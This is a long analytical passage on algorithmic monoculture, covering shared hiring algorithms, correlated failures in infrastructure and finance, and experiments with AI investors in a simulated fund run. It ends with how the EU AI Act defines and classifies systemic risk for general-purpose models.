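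Their boldest reply is that one algorithm could combine all the separate judgements. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and compared an ordinary shared score, a separate score for each firm, and a shared score that averaged all the separate ones. The averaged score produced the best hires, the separate scores came a close second, and the ordinary shared score came last. Averaging does best because every decision uses every firm's information. If 25 firms make independent errors that are typically about 0.5, their average is typically off by only about 0.1.

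This shows that a shared tool need not be worse, but it is a weak defence of existing shared tools. Someone would first have to collect every firm's separate judgement, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A foundation model that two hundred retailers use contains none of the retailers' own estimates of their applicants.

They also expect competition to help, since a firm can gain by finding good people the common algorithm overlooks. That is plausible if the firm has a really informative new test. But in the example with Ana, the firm that kept its independent evaluator improved the overall result while making itself slightly worse off.

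### The same people shut out

A fairness argument against monoculture doesn't depend on the average quality of hires. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin by asking whether an arbitrary rejection wrongs anyone. They imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They settle on defining an arbitrary choice as one made in a way that serves the chooser's own aims badly. A rejected applicant who complains about this is in effect claiming that the employer has a duty to serve its own interests, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. Racial discrimination and broken promises do wrong applicants, but not because they are arbitrary.

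Their judgement changes when the same rule applies everywhere. If one tool wrongly rejects a person at every employer or bank, that person loses access to an important part of life, which is objectionable under many otherwise different moral theories. Excluding someone so widely therefore requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even help the employers. Employers do benefit from an accurate rule, but their interest in it may not be enough to justify the exclusion.

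A tool can treat all racial groups equally by every usual measure and still shut an individual out of many opportunities. This can happen without a single dominant seller, since tools trained on the same data can pick up the same quirk. Creel and Hellman cite software that seemed to detect pneumonia in lung scans but was partly recognising the word "PORTABLE", which one hospital's mobile scanner stamped on its images. The wrong is more serious when the person loses more opportunities or more important ones. Creel and Hellman favour deliberate randomisation as a remedy.

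Hedden and Raghavan dispute the inference from repeated rejection to wider exclusion. They again argue mainly that, with a fixed number of jobs, sharing a model changes who goes without one but not how many people do. In a manuscript they discuss, Creel says applicants had a chance at a job only if their CVs reached a human. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They grant that an interview can give an applicant practice and encouragement, but consider this minor if no job follows. This slightly understates the value of interviews, because employers learn new things about the people they meet, so who gets an interview also affects who gets hired.

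The number of jobs filled may not be fixed either. If ten firms with one vacancy each all interview the same five people, at least five vacancies stay open. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies this congestion with a model in which firms choose simultaneously whom to interview and then make an offer to everyone who passes. Hedden and Raghavan treat congestion as a small caveat. The effect may be small over a year, because firms can search again, but the delay harms an applicant who needs a job this month.

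Another version of the objection concerns groups. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. If they share an algorithm that puts every member of a minority in the bottom ten, nobody in that minority gets a job. Separate algorithms can also exclude the whole group, even if not all 90 are equally biased, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second goes without a job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether sharing an algorithm is worse for groups depends on what kinds of bias real algorithms have. Sharing guarantees that some group is shut out if every available algorithm puts a group at the bottom, and that no group is shut out if none of them does.

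Real tools seem to lie between those extremes. *When the Same Filter Reads Everyone*, a blog post by samiopenlife, reports that in a 2026 study of one vendor's hiring tools, about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged them by American legal standards. The other 74% did not, so even one vendor's models differed in whether they disadvantaged Black applicants by that measure.

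Hedden and Raghavan show that separate hiring algorithms, like a shared one, can leave the same people unemployed year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both rankings are reversed the next year, the firms still hire A and C, and B is again left out. If the firms had shared a ranking that put B last in the first year and higher in the second, B would have had a job in the second year.

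These replies work against the claim that sharing a model excludes *more* people. They work less well against Creel and Hellman's complaint that a person can lose every opportunity for no good reason. Peng and Garg's model supports that complaint, because firms that share a score miss more of the people they would have hired with full information. Hedden and Raghavan count this as lost information rather than unfairness, though the applicant loses the job either way.

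### Gaming the tool and finding its mistakes

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether sharing a tool takes away people's control over their prospects. An applicant who learns from one rejection can do better with the next employer, unless both employers rely on the same central score. But a sensible shared tool would take new qualifications and recent work into account. The opposite worry is that tricks that raise the score without improving the applicant become more valuable when they work on every employer. That seems right for a simple tool, but even with many tools, an applicant can choose one employer and learn to fool its test. Hedden and Raghavan find no general answer, and it is hard to see how there could be one without knowing how easy each tool is to fool.

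Hedden and Raghavan take the last objection, that monoculture discourages exploration, more seriously. Suppose a recruitment website ranks candidates by how well they have done so far. If the first few recruiters happen to ignore a good candidate, she drops down the list, and the website never collects the evidence that would correct her ranking. If recruiters used separate systems, being ignored on one would not lower her rank on the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options. When everyone picks whichever option has the better record, separate groups with their own records will, given enough time, identify the better option more often than one large group with a shared record.

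Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person and most have to go further down the list. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate judgements still gave better results than an ordinary shared judgement. A shared judgement that pooled everyone's initial information led to the best hires.

Outside hiring, they expect self-interest to restore some variety. If all drug companies used one algorithm to find promising compounds, they wouldn't all pursue the top one, since only one company can patent it. This argument is persuasive when people make the final choice, but less so when they leave it to language models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which players earned more by choosing differently from each other. People did so, but the language models' choices remained about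 as similar as before. The same paper simulates a freight market in which AI agents act for the shippers. The agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they continued to agree depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models.

### What sharing has in its favour

The most obvious reason to share a model is that it may be much better than anything a deployer could build. In the example with Ana, sharing stopped being harmful once the algorithm ranked her first about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the evaluators. The gap between a leading language model and a tool built by a small retailer may well be wider than that.

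Sharing a model can also bring together data that no single deployer has. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, examines qualified people who belong to a rare group that the training data may miss entirely. Suppose the group makes up one applicant in a thousand, and a model needs at least one example to judge its members properly. An employer with 1,000 past applications has a 37% chance of having none from the group. If five employers each train a model on their own 1,000 applications, there is a 0.7% chance that all five models miss the group. If they pool their data and train one model, it has the same 0.7% chance of missing the group. Pooling therefore makes members of the group no more likely to be rejected by all five employers, and makes each employer far more likely to judge them properly.

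That benefit depends on the employers pooling their data as well as sharing a model. If all five buy a model trained on one employer's 1,000 applications, the chance that they all turn the group away rises from 0.7% to 37%. Training five different models on those same 1,000 applications would not help, because if the data contained no example from the group, all five models would lack one.

A shared model is easier to examine too. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when firms share one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets hired, whereas with many algorithms the outcome also depends on which firm moves first. It also helps to have only one model to test. Suppose, much as in the earlier example, that a screening tool wrongly rejects 14% of good applicants with a career break and 10% of other good applicants. An auditor would need about 1,000 people of each kind, with known abilities,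 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor could run the same CVs through two hundred separate tools, but would need access to all of them. At the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the audit would also flag about ten tools that had no such bias. However, an audit of a shared model doesn't cover the instructions that each deployer adds to it.

Finally, a provider can fix a defect for every user at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed the flaw in its Copilot assistant on its own servers. With two hundred separate tools, each firm would have to find and fix its own version of the defect, and the most careless might never do so. The advantage is greatest for hosted models, and it disappears if the provider doesn't look for the defect.

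### From job applicants to power grids

Much of the debate depends on the fact that hiring firms compete for a limited supply of good candidates, which infrastructure operators don't usually do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theorem while warning that dependence on a few similar models could lead to a global outage of infrastructure. The warning may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a model can do harm even without a breakdown, because the second firm has to choose from the candidates the first has left. If two grid operators use the same model to forecast electricity demand, one operator's use of a good forecast doesn't prevent the other from having one. A more accurate forecast helps both, as long as the model doesn't fail.

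The best defence of monoculture doesn't apply to blackouts either. Hedden and Raghavan's argument relies on a fixed number of places, so that one person's loss is another's gain. They think lending and college admissions are roughly like this, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. In a blackout, nobody gains from what others lose. Creel and Hellman's argument applies in some cases, such as that of a patient whose symptoms the same triage software underrates at every hospital in the region. But a blackout cuts off everyone, and the problem is the amount of harm rather than unfairness to anyone in particular.

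The argument about exploration fits infrastructure better than hiring. Suppose every water company uses the same model to decide which pumps to inspect. If the model wrongly rates one type of pump as safe, no company inspects that type or discovers the error until the pumps fail. A shortage of candidates forces employers to consider people further down the model's ranking, but nothing similar forces water companies to inspect pumps further down theirs.

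For infrastructure, the strongest argument against sharing is joint failure, which most of the hiring models leave out. Suppose two neighbouring grid operators can cover for each other, and each has its own control model that fails on 2% of days. A shared model would fail on only 1% of days. Switching would cut each operator's failures from about seven days a year to under four, so each would have good reason to switch if it bears only the losses from its own failures. But if the separate models fail independently, both are down on the same day about once in seven years. With the shared model, both are down almost four days a year. To keep joint failures as rare as before, the shared model could fail on only 0.04% of days, one-fiftieth the rate of each separate model.

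That figure depends heavily on the models failing independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.4, roughly what researchers have measured for wrong answers by different language models, both would be down on the same day about three days a year. A shared model that failed on 0.8% of days would then do no worse. Outages at separately hosted models are probably less correlated than wrong answers on a test, unless the models run in the same data centre. An operator can't tell which case applies from its own failure records, because the answer also depends on what its neighbour runs.

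## Common exposure in finance and how far the comparison holds

Bank supervisors have long faced the same problem as grid operators. A bank can estimate the risk of its own loans and bonds, but whether it would fail at the same time as its rivals depends on what they own. Economists call it common exposure when many institutions share a holding or a dependency, so that one shock hits them all.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists common exposure among five sources of systemic risk, which in finance means the risk of a disruption to the whole system that seriously harms the economy. The paper was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system. The other four sources it lists are long-term lending with money that savers can withdraw at any time,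 chains of debts between institutions, vital services with very few suppliers, and heavy borrowing. The paper compares common exposure to a lack of diversity in nature, where one change in the climate can bring down an entire biological system.

### Two banks and two assets

Suppose there are two banks and two assets, say a pool of mortgages and a pool of business loans. Each asset pays back an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and the two payments are independent. A bank needs at least 10 to repay its depositors and fails if it gets less.

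If one bank holds only the mortgages and the other only the business loans, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it fails only when the two payments add up to less than 20, which happens 2% of the time. Each bank is then a fifth as likely to fail, but their holdings are identical, so they always fail together and the chance of a joint failure doubles.

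| | Each bank fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| One bank holds them 70:30, the other 30:70 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Each bank holds half of both | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would prefer the last row. That is the right choice unless a double failure is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a single one. Above that ratio the lopsided mix is better, and complete separation is best only if a double failure is at least about 38 times as bad. A double failure probably is more than twice as bad, because when only one bank fails, the other can buy its loans and take on its customers.

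Wolf Wagner (2010) proved more generally, in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises*, that when banks spread their money more widely, each one becomes less likely to fail, but a crisis that takes down all of them becomes more likely. Banks left to themselves spread their money too widely, because each counts the gain in its own safety and ignores the harm of being in trouble at the same time as the others.

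In their paper on the "Regulator's Dilemma", mentioned earlier, Nicholas Beale, Robert May and colleagues (2011) studied the same conflict with more banks and more assets. They concluded that banks should each spread their risks, but in different ways, much as in the middle row of the table. Two quantities explained most of the expected cost to society: how much risk the individual banks carried, and how much their holdings differed. Anyone supervising shared AI models would want the same two quantities. A deployer can estimate how often its own model fails, but nobody routinely measures how much that model differs from the ones other deployers use.

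### Forced sales

The banks in that example lose money when their assets fall in value, but they have no effect on asset prices. Real banks sell assets when they are in trouble, and their selling lowers the price.

Suppose ten banks each own €100 million of the same bond, bought with €5 million of their own capital and €95 million of borrowed money. Their lenders insist that a bank's holdings never exceed twenty times its capital. Bad news then lowers the bond's price by 1%, and each bank loses €1 million. With €4 million of capital left, each bank can hold only €80 million of bonds, so it has to sell €19 million of the €99 million it still owns.

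If every €100 million of sales pushes the price down by 1%, the €190 million that the ten banks sell lowers it by another 1.9%. That costs each bank a further €1.5 million and forces it to sell again. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by more than 9% and each bank has lost about €4.6 million of its €5 million. (This assumes that each round of sales goes through before the price moves.) If only one of the ten had owned the bond, it would have lost about €1.2 million.

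No bank in this example acted foolishly, and the original bad news accounts for less than a quarter of the damage. Forced sales turn a common cause into contagion because each bank's sales hurt the others. They can also hurt a bank that never took the original risk, if it holds assets that the troubled banks have to sell.

In August 2007, several American hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who later studied the episode, thought that one large fund had probably sold in a hurry and lowered the prices of shares that the others also held. The funds' separate models had led them to similar portfolios.

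### How the parts match

The comparison with shared AI models is easiest to judge one part at a time.

| | Banks that share an asset | Deployers that share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A bond that many banks own | The model, or a component of it |
| Shock | Borrowers default, or investors fear they will | An outage, a bad update, a withdrawal or a defect |
| Loss | A fall in price that every owner can see | Stopped work, or wrong decisions that may go unnoticed |
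| Amplifier | Forced sales | Users crowding onto other services, or a queue for repairs |
| Rescuer | A central bank, or a bank that didn't own the bond | The provider, a second model, or staff who can do the work |

The comparison holds quite well for the asset and the shock. In both finance and AI, each organisation makes a sensible choice and can't see the danger in its own records. The exposure can also be indirect. Cecchetti and colleagues note that a bank may unknowingly be exposed to a weak institution through a business partner. A retailer can be exposed to a fragile model in the same way, if its software supplier has built a tool on it. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a flaw in a shared model could make many institutions fail at once, and that traditional stress tests capture this risk poorly because they follow what banks owe one another.

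The comparison holds less well for losses. When a bond's price falls, every owner learns of the loss that day and may have to act on it, but a model's wrong answer has no price to reveal the error. If a credit-scoring model underrates self-employed people for two years, the lenders that use it have fewer self-employed customers, and their accounts don't show the good loans they didn't make. So a defect in a model is less likely to start a panic and more likely to last. Prices can also be slow to reveal losses. Many American mortgage securities traded close to their full value until 2007, when their owners discovered that they had all made the same mistake.

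AI errors can also do serious harm without setting off a chain reaction. Most of the loss in the bond example came from the selling, whereas triage software that misjudges urgent cases at forty hospitals harms patients directly. A central bank can stop a spiral of forced sales by lending banks money until the panic passes, but the hospital errors involve no such spiral. Outages fit the financial pattern better, since users who leave a broken service can overload the next one.

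A model can be easier to repair than a bad loan. The provider of a hosted model can restore it for every customer within hours, whereas no similar fix can make a bankrupt borrower solvent. But the repair doesn't reverse decisions already made using the model. Deployers also depend on the provider for the repair, and the provider is usually the source of the problem. A central bank, by contrast, exists partly to lend in a crisis and is not a party to the bad investments. A model provider may be slow to find the fault, or may have withdrawn the model deliberately.

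The puzzle of the two banks applies only partly to AI models. Suppose two models are each down 1% of the time, independently. If one hospital uses the first model and another uses the second, each hospital is without a model 1% of the time, and both are without one at the same time 0.01% of the time. If each hospital can instead switch to whichever model is working, each is without a model only 0.01% of the time, and the chance that both are without one is still 0.01%. Giving the hospitals identical access doesn't make a joint outage more likely, because a working model fully replaces the one that is down, whereas the good loans in half of a bank's portfolio may not cover the losses on the other half.

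Deployers face the bankers' problem again if they blend the answers of two models instead of keeping one in reserve. If every lender averages the same two credit scores, a very large error in one score can distort every lender's average. The hospital calculation also assumes that the second model can handle everybody switching to it at once.

### Two problems for financial firms

Banks and investment funds face both dangers that Zurich's researchers described, a shared supplier and similar behaviour by separate systems. A supplier's outage affects banks much as it affects hospitals. If ten banks run their fraud checks on one hosted model and it goes down, all ten must delay payments or let them through unchecked.

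Similar behaviour is particularly dangerous in markets. Funds whose models interpret a central bank's announcement in the same way may all sell the same bonds within minutes, even if every model works as intended. The forced-sale mechanism applies directly here because acting on an answer such as "sell" affects the market price. One fund's mistaken sale causes losses for the others, some of which may then have to sell too.

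People in finance were making similar decisions long before language models existed. Cecchetti and colleagues note that everyone in finance learns the same theory from the same textbooks, and that risk managers all try to follow best practice. They report that four suppliers hold more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. They expect AI to make this kind of herding worse. They mention the opposing view that models may make markets more efficient by processing information better than people do, but reply that this holds only if markets are perfect.

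AI may also speed up a sell-off. On 6 May 2010, computer trading contributed to a "flash crash" in American share futures. Such crashes have done limited damage so far because prices soon recovered, but Cecchetti and colleagues think AI could spread rapid reactions beyond high-frequency traders.

### Experiments with artificial investors

Researchers have begun to test whether AI investors act alike. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put AI agents into a simulated fund that can suffer something like a bank run. The conclusions are their own, not the ECB's.

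The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave early and 20 never do. Anyone who leaves gets 1. Anyone who stays gets

payoff for staying = 2 × health × (50 − 1.25 × leavers) / (50 − leavers)

where "health" is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale that the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1, and "leavers" is the number of other investors who get out. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell investments at a loss to pay the leavers, at the expense of those who remain.

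At a health of 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if none of the other 29 investors leave and 0.72 if they all do. An investor does better by staying if at most 13 others leave, and by leaving if more do. Leaving is always better when health is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, and the theory allows two stable outcomes, one where everybody stays and one where everybody leaves.

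One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method related to those common in automated trading. After 500,000 practice rounds, these agents all left when the fund's health was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then changed the fund so that it sometimes paid nothing to those who stayed and paid them more at other times, keeping the average payoff the same. The Q-learning agents now left even when the fund was so healthy that staying was better whatever the others did. A few bad experiences had taught them to avoid staying, and because they then rarely stayed, they gathered little evidence that would have taught them otherwise.

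The other group consisted of 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All received identical instructions, and the researchers set the model's randomness to zero. These agents compared average payoffs correctly, and the possibility of getting nothing made almost no difference to them. They also agreed whenever one choice was clearly better, but in the middle range some left and some stayed. In their written reasoning, some copies expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, while others assumed the rest were equally likely to leave or stay, or planned for the worst outcome.

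Copies of one model behaved differently, as they did in Vaid's cheating experiments. When a problem has several defensible answers, tiny numerical differences between runs can change which one a copy gives.

That disagreement may not carry over to real markets, because real investors don't all have the same information. When each copy got its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's health, the copies' beliefs about one another became more alike, and they left or stayed around a common threshold. In a short account of the work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues present such private information as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour. It would make a run easier to foresee, but a common threshold also lets a modest piece of bad news make everyone leave at once.

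These experiments used one language model in one simple game, so they can't show how a market would behave if a third of its investors used Claude, a third used Gemini and the rest decided for themselves. They do suggest that the kind of AI investors use matters a good deal, since two systems with the same aims in the same fund produced very different runs.

Herding in the narrow sense means copying other people's trades instead of acting on one's own information, and it can be rational. Suppose each investor gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier investors did. The first two followed their own hints and bought. The third has a hint to sell. If the price hasn't moved, two hints to buy and one to sell give a 70% chance that buying is right, so the third investor should copy the others. But the fourth investor learns nothing new from that purchase, and if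 the first two hints were wrong, later investors can repeat the mistake.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who work in the Federal Reserve System, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information than people had and followed the market trend less. Hansen and Lee conclude that more reliance on AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles.

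Hansen and Lee also found exceptions. Explicitly telling the models to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding is profitable, and a trading firm is very likely to give its model that instruction. In other variations, the models showed some human biases.

Even the main result addresses only part of the concern about monoculture. In such experiments, researchers give each participant a separate hint. Two funds that use the same model to interpret the same announcement in effect share one hint, so they can make the same trade without watching each other. An aversion to copying would limit contagion between the funds, but it would not remove the common cause of their trades.

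### What fund holdings can show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for signs of convergence in real portfolios. Large investment managers in the United States must report their shareholdings every quarter, and Meng and Chen collected 99.5 million of these holdings from 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024. Their main comparison ends in 2022 and covers managers with at least $500 million.

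The similarity score for each pair of portfolios runs from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (the same holdings in the same proportions). The average was 0.089 from 2013 to the autumn of 2016, and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose more, from 38% to 52%. Average similarity reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

These measurements show that portfolios became a little more alike, but they don't establish that AI was the reason. Meng and Chen label the years after the autumn of 2016 "post-AI" because that is roughly when asset managers began to apply deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. The label only marks a date, six years before ChatGPT, and much else changed after it. Index funds grew. A few technology companies also came to make up a much larger part of the stock market, so a manager who held the market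 in proportion would have come to resemble other managers without buying any shares.

The paper traces the spread of AI by counting company filings that contain the words "artificial intelligence". There were 196 in 2013, 3,753 in 2018 and at least 10,000 a year from 2021, 10,000 being the most the search tool can count. These filings come from all kinds of companies, not just investment managers, and a company may mention AI because it uses the technology, fears it or wants to impress shareholders.

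The yearly counts have a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity. Meng and Chen report a probability of less than 1% that so strong a correlation would arise by chance, but with only ten to twelve yearly observations, the figure should be between about 6% and 10%. Two quantities that both rose over the decade would also tend to be correlated anyway.

The paper's attempt to isolate cause and effect has a similar weakness. To measure how receptive each manager was to technology before AI arrived, it uses the proportion of the manager's early portfolio in the 50 most widely held securities. That looks more like a measure of a taste for popular shares, and it is unsurprising that managers who held popular shares in 2014 later held much the same shares as everyone else. Meng and Chen do allow for index-style investing and for holdings in the very largest companies, and the pattern also appears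 among managers with no index-style holdings. They describe the evidence as suggestive rather than definitive.

The data don't measure AI use. The estimate that 70% of managers had adopted AI is based on the rise in similarity, which adoption is supposed to explain.

The paper's estimate that AI makes losses in a crash 18% to 54% larger comes from a theoretical model. In that model, AI predictions influence prices, which then feed into the next predictions. If each round of this feedback adds between 15% and 35% of the previous round's loss, the total is between 1 / (1 − 0.15) = 1.18 and 1 / (1 − 0.35) = 1.54 times the original loss. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has observed those percentages directly. Quarterly reports could not show them, because a crash driven by automated trading can end within an afternoon.

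### What authorities say about shared suppliers

Central banks worry at least as much about shared suppliers as about similar decisions. Their statements on the subject have become firmer since 2024, but the evidence behind them has not grown as quickly.

Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an ECB article, that if financial firms adopted AI tools widely and a few suppliers dominated, operational risk might rise and some suppliers might become too big to fail. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, included dependence on outside suppliers and market correlation among its main concerns about AI in a November 2024 report.

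Cecchetti and colleagues ranked the features of AI that could make systemic risk worse, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the concentration of providers second and the uniformity of models third. They state that thousands of companies use models from a very small number of providers, but the only market share they give for generative AI is a blog post's estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of subscriptions. That figure is little help in working out what banks depend on. They treat the failure of a supplier nobody can replace as a separate source of risk from common exposure, with the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 (which they misdate to 2025) as the example. A dominant model provider would be a source of both risks.

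They are also wary of open models that anybody can download. Such models would reduce dependence on a few companies, but they might escape oversight and create exposures that no authority could foresee. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a SUERF policy note based on the study, acknowledges that the effect of AI on the economy remains uncertain in the medium and long term.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, now states the point unconditionally. Its foreword says that growing cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" are amplifying operational risk for companies and public authorities. The same issue contains a longer article on the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), which the ECB released on 18 November.

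EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) warns that financial firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. One bank may score loans with a model that another uses to detect fraud and an asset manager uses for research. The three would look quite different to a supervisor who asked only what they did with AI, but an outage of that model would stop all three.

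A bank could also be exposed even if it used no AI itself. The article notes that banks lend to companies whose business AI is changing, and those companies may depend on the same few providers. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a more dramatic case, in which the failure of an AI system that runs an electricity grid or telephone network paralyses payments and trading.

According to EconoTimes, the measured findings in the ECB article are about AI adoption. About 20% of EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points from the year before. American surveys found more use in finance, information technology and professional services than in manufacturing. The article also presents a new indicator of which companies are exposed to AI's opportunities and risks, and these too are mostly in information technology and finance. None of these figures shows how many banks rely on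 the same model. The article calls for better data on AI use.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, where people from the industry discuss AI with regulators, has taken up the same question. According to minutes quoted in Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, the group concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially in models and computing, where there may be few alternatives. If that is right, individual banks can't solve the problem just by choosing different suppliers.

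A British survey, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, comes closer to measuring common exposure. It found that about a third of the AI applications at financial firms came from outside suppliers. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% in their category. The survey is old by AI standards. It also counts how often firms named a supplier, not what would stop if that supplier failed, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings counts as much as one that uses it to approve payments.

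## What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

If most of Europe's banks lost the same AI model on the same day, a bank supervisor would call that a systemic risk, whatever the cause. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, for risks that providers of the most powerful foundation models must assess and reduce. But its definition is based on a model's capabilities rather than on what would stop working without it, so it isn't clear that correlated failures qualify.

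Negotiators added the term "systemic risk" to the Act late, in the political deal of December 2023. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for software that sorts job applicants, for example, and little attention to the underlying model. The member states agreed on their version on 6 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) analysed a leaked draft of the December 2023 deal. The draft drew partly on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but also required the risk to be specific to a model's "high impact capabilities". Kutterer listed the match between systemic risk and high capability among the deal's difficulties.

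### The definition piece by piece

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

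High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls this definition recursive because the standard is whatever the best models have reached so far. A model that two hundred lenders adopted when it was among the best may fall behind within a year. It would then no longer have high-impact capabilities under the definition, even if all two hundred lenders still used it.

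Most of the dispute comes from the words "specific to". In the strict sense, a risk is systemic only if less capable models could not pose it, just as a disease is specific to cats if no other animal catches it. In the looser sense, it is enough that the capabilities contribute to the risk, just as costs are specific to a project if they arise from it.

The condition about market impact is easier to meet. Either reach or harm can satisfy it, so a bank outage could qualify through the model's reach even though financial loss is not on the list of harms. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, observes that the list looks closed but the phrase "society as a whole" makes it open in practice. Palumbo also doubts that the reference to the market excludes much. The EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal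 market, and large harms to society tend to affect the market too.

The propagation condition fits shared models well. The value chain runs from the model provider through the downstream provider to the deployer, and a defect in the weights follows the same route. A faulty update that reaches forty hospitals has therefore spread at scale across the value chain, even if no hospital passed it to another. This is an inference from the wording, and no authority seems to have confirmed it.

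The Act's general definition of "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its severity, but does not include whether harms coincide. A provider that assesses the risk to each customer separately will miss the extra harm of a joint failure, unless it treats that failure as a separate harm with its own probability and severity.

### How a model is classified

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" them.

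For the first route there is a shortcut. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, engineers estimate the total as

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where the parameters are, roughly speaking, the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations and stays below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

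A provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of rebutting it, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The provider has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). No one has to count the provider's customers at this stage, although a bank supervisor would ask about them first.

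The number of customers matters only if the Commission designates a model by its own decision. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, training computation, types of input and output, and test results. The other two concern its use. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users. Carey puts this at one million, but the annex gives no number for end-users.

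A threshold of 10,000 business users is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. But a model that reaches it isn't automatically classified as having systemic risk, because the threshold covers only one of the seven criteria the Commission has to consider.

The count is also a poor guide to correlated failure. If a software firm builds a screening tool on a model and sells it to two hundred retailers, the model provider may see only one business user. Thirty electricity grid operators would count as thirty users, however many homes depend on them. People who download open weights may not register with the developer. None of the seven criteria covers what users do with the model. Carey points out that a model below the computing threshold could still pose a systemic risk if somebody built it into critical infrastructure.

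In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) warn that counting only a model's API customers can seriously understate its reach. They propose that companies also report how many people use products built on the model each month. However, they define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, which leaves out people such as a loan applicant whom a model assesses but who never interacts with it. They also exclude the use of models in infrastructure, healthcare and finance from their study, though they accept that models used in these settings may pose systemic risk.

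### The term in banking and platform law

The EU's legal definition of systemic risk for banking and finance, which Carey quotes, begins "a risk of disruption in the financial system". It specifies the system at risk but not the cause, so a faulty software update would qualify if it stopped enough payments. The AI Act does roughly the opposite, since it restricts the cause to high-impact capabilities and doesn't specify which system might be harmed.

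Carey also cites the economists Kaufman and Scott, who treat correlated movements among most or all parts of a system as evidence of systemic risk. Article 3(65) contains nothing equivalent, so a provider could apply the whole definition without asking whether its customers would fail together.

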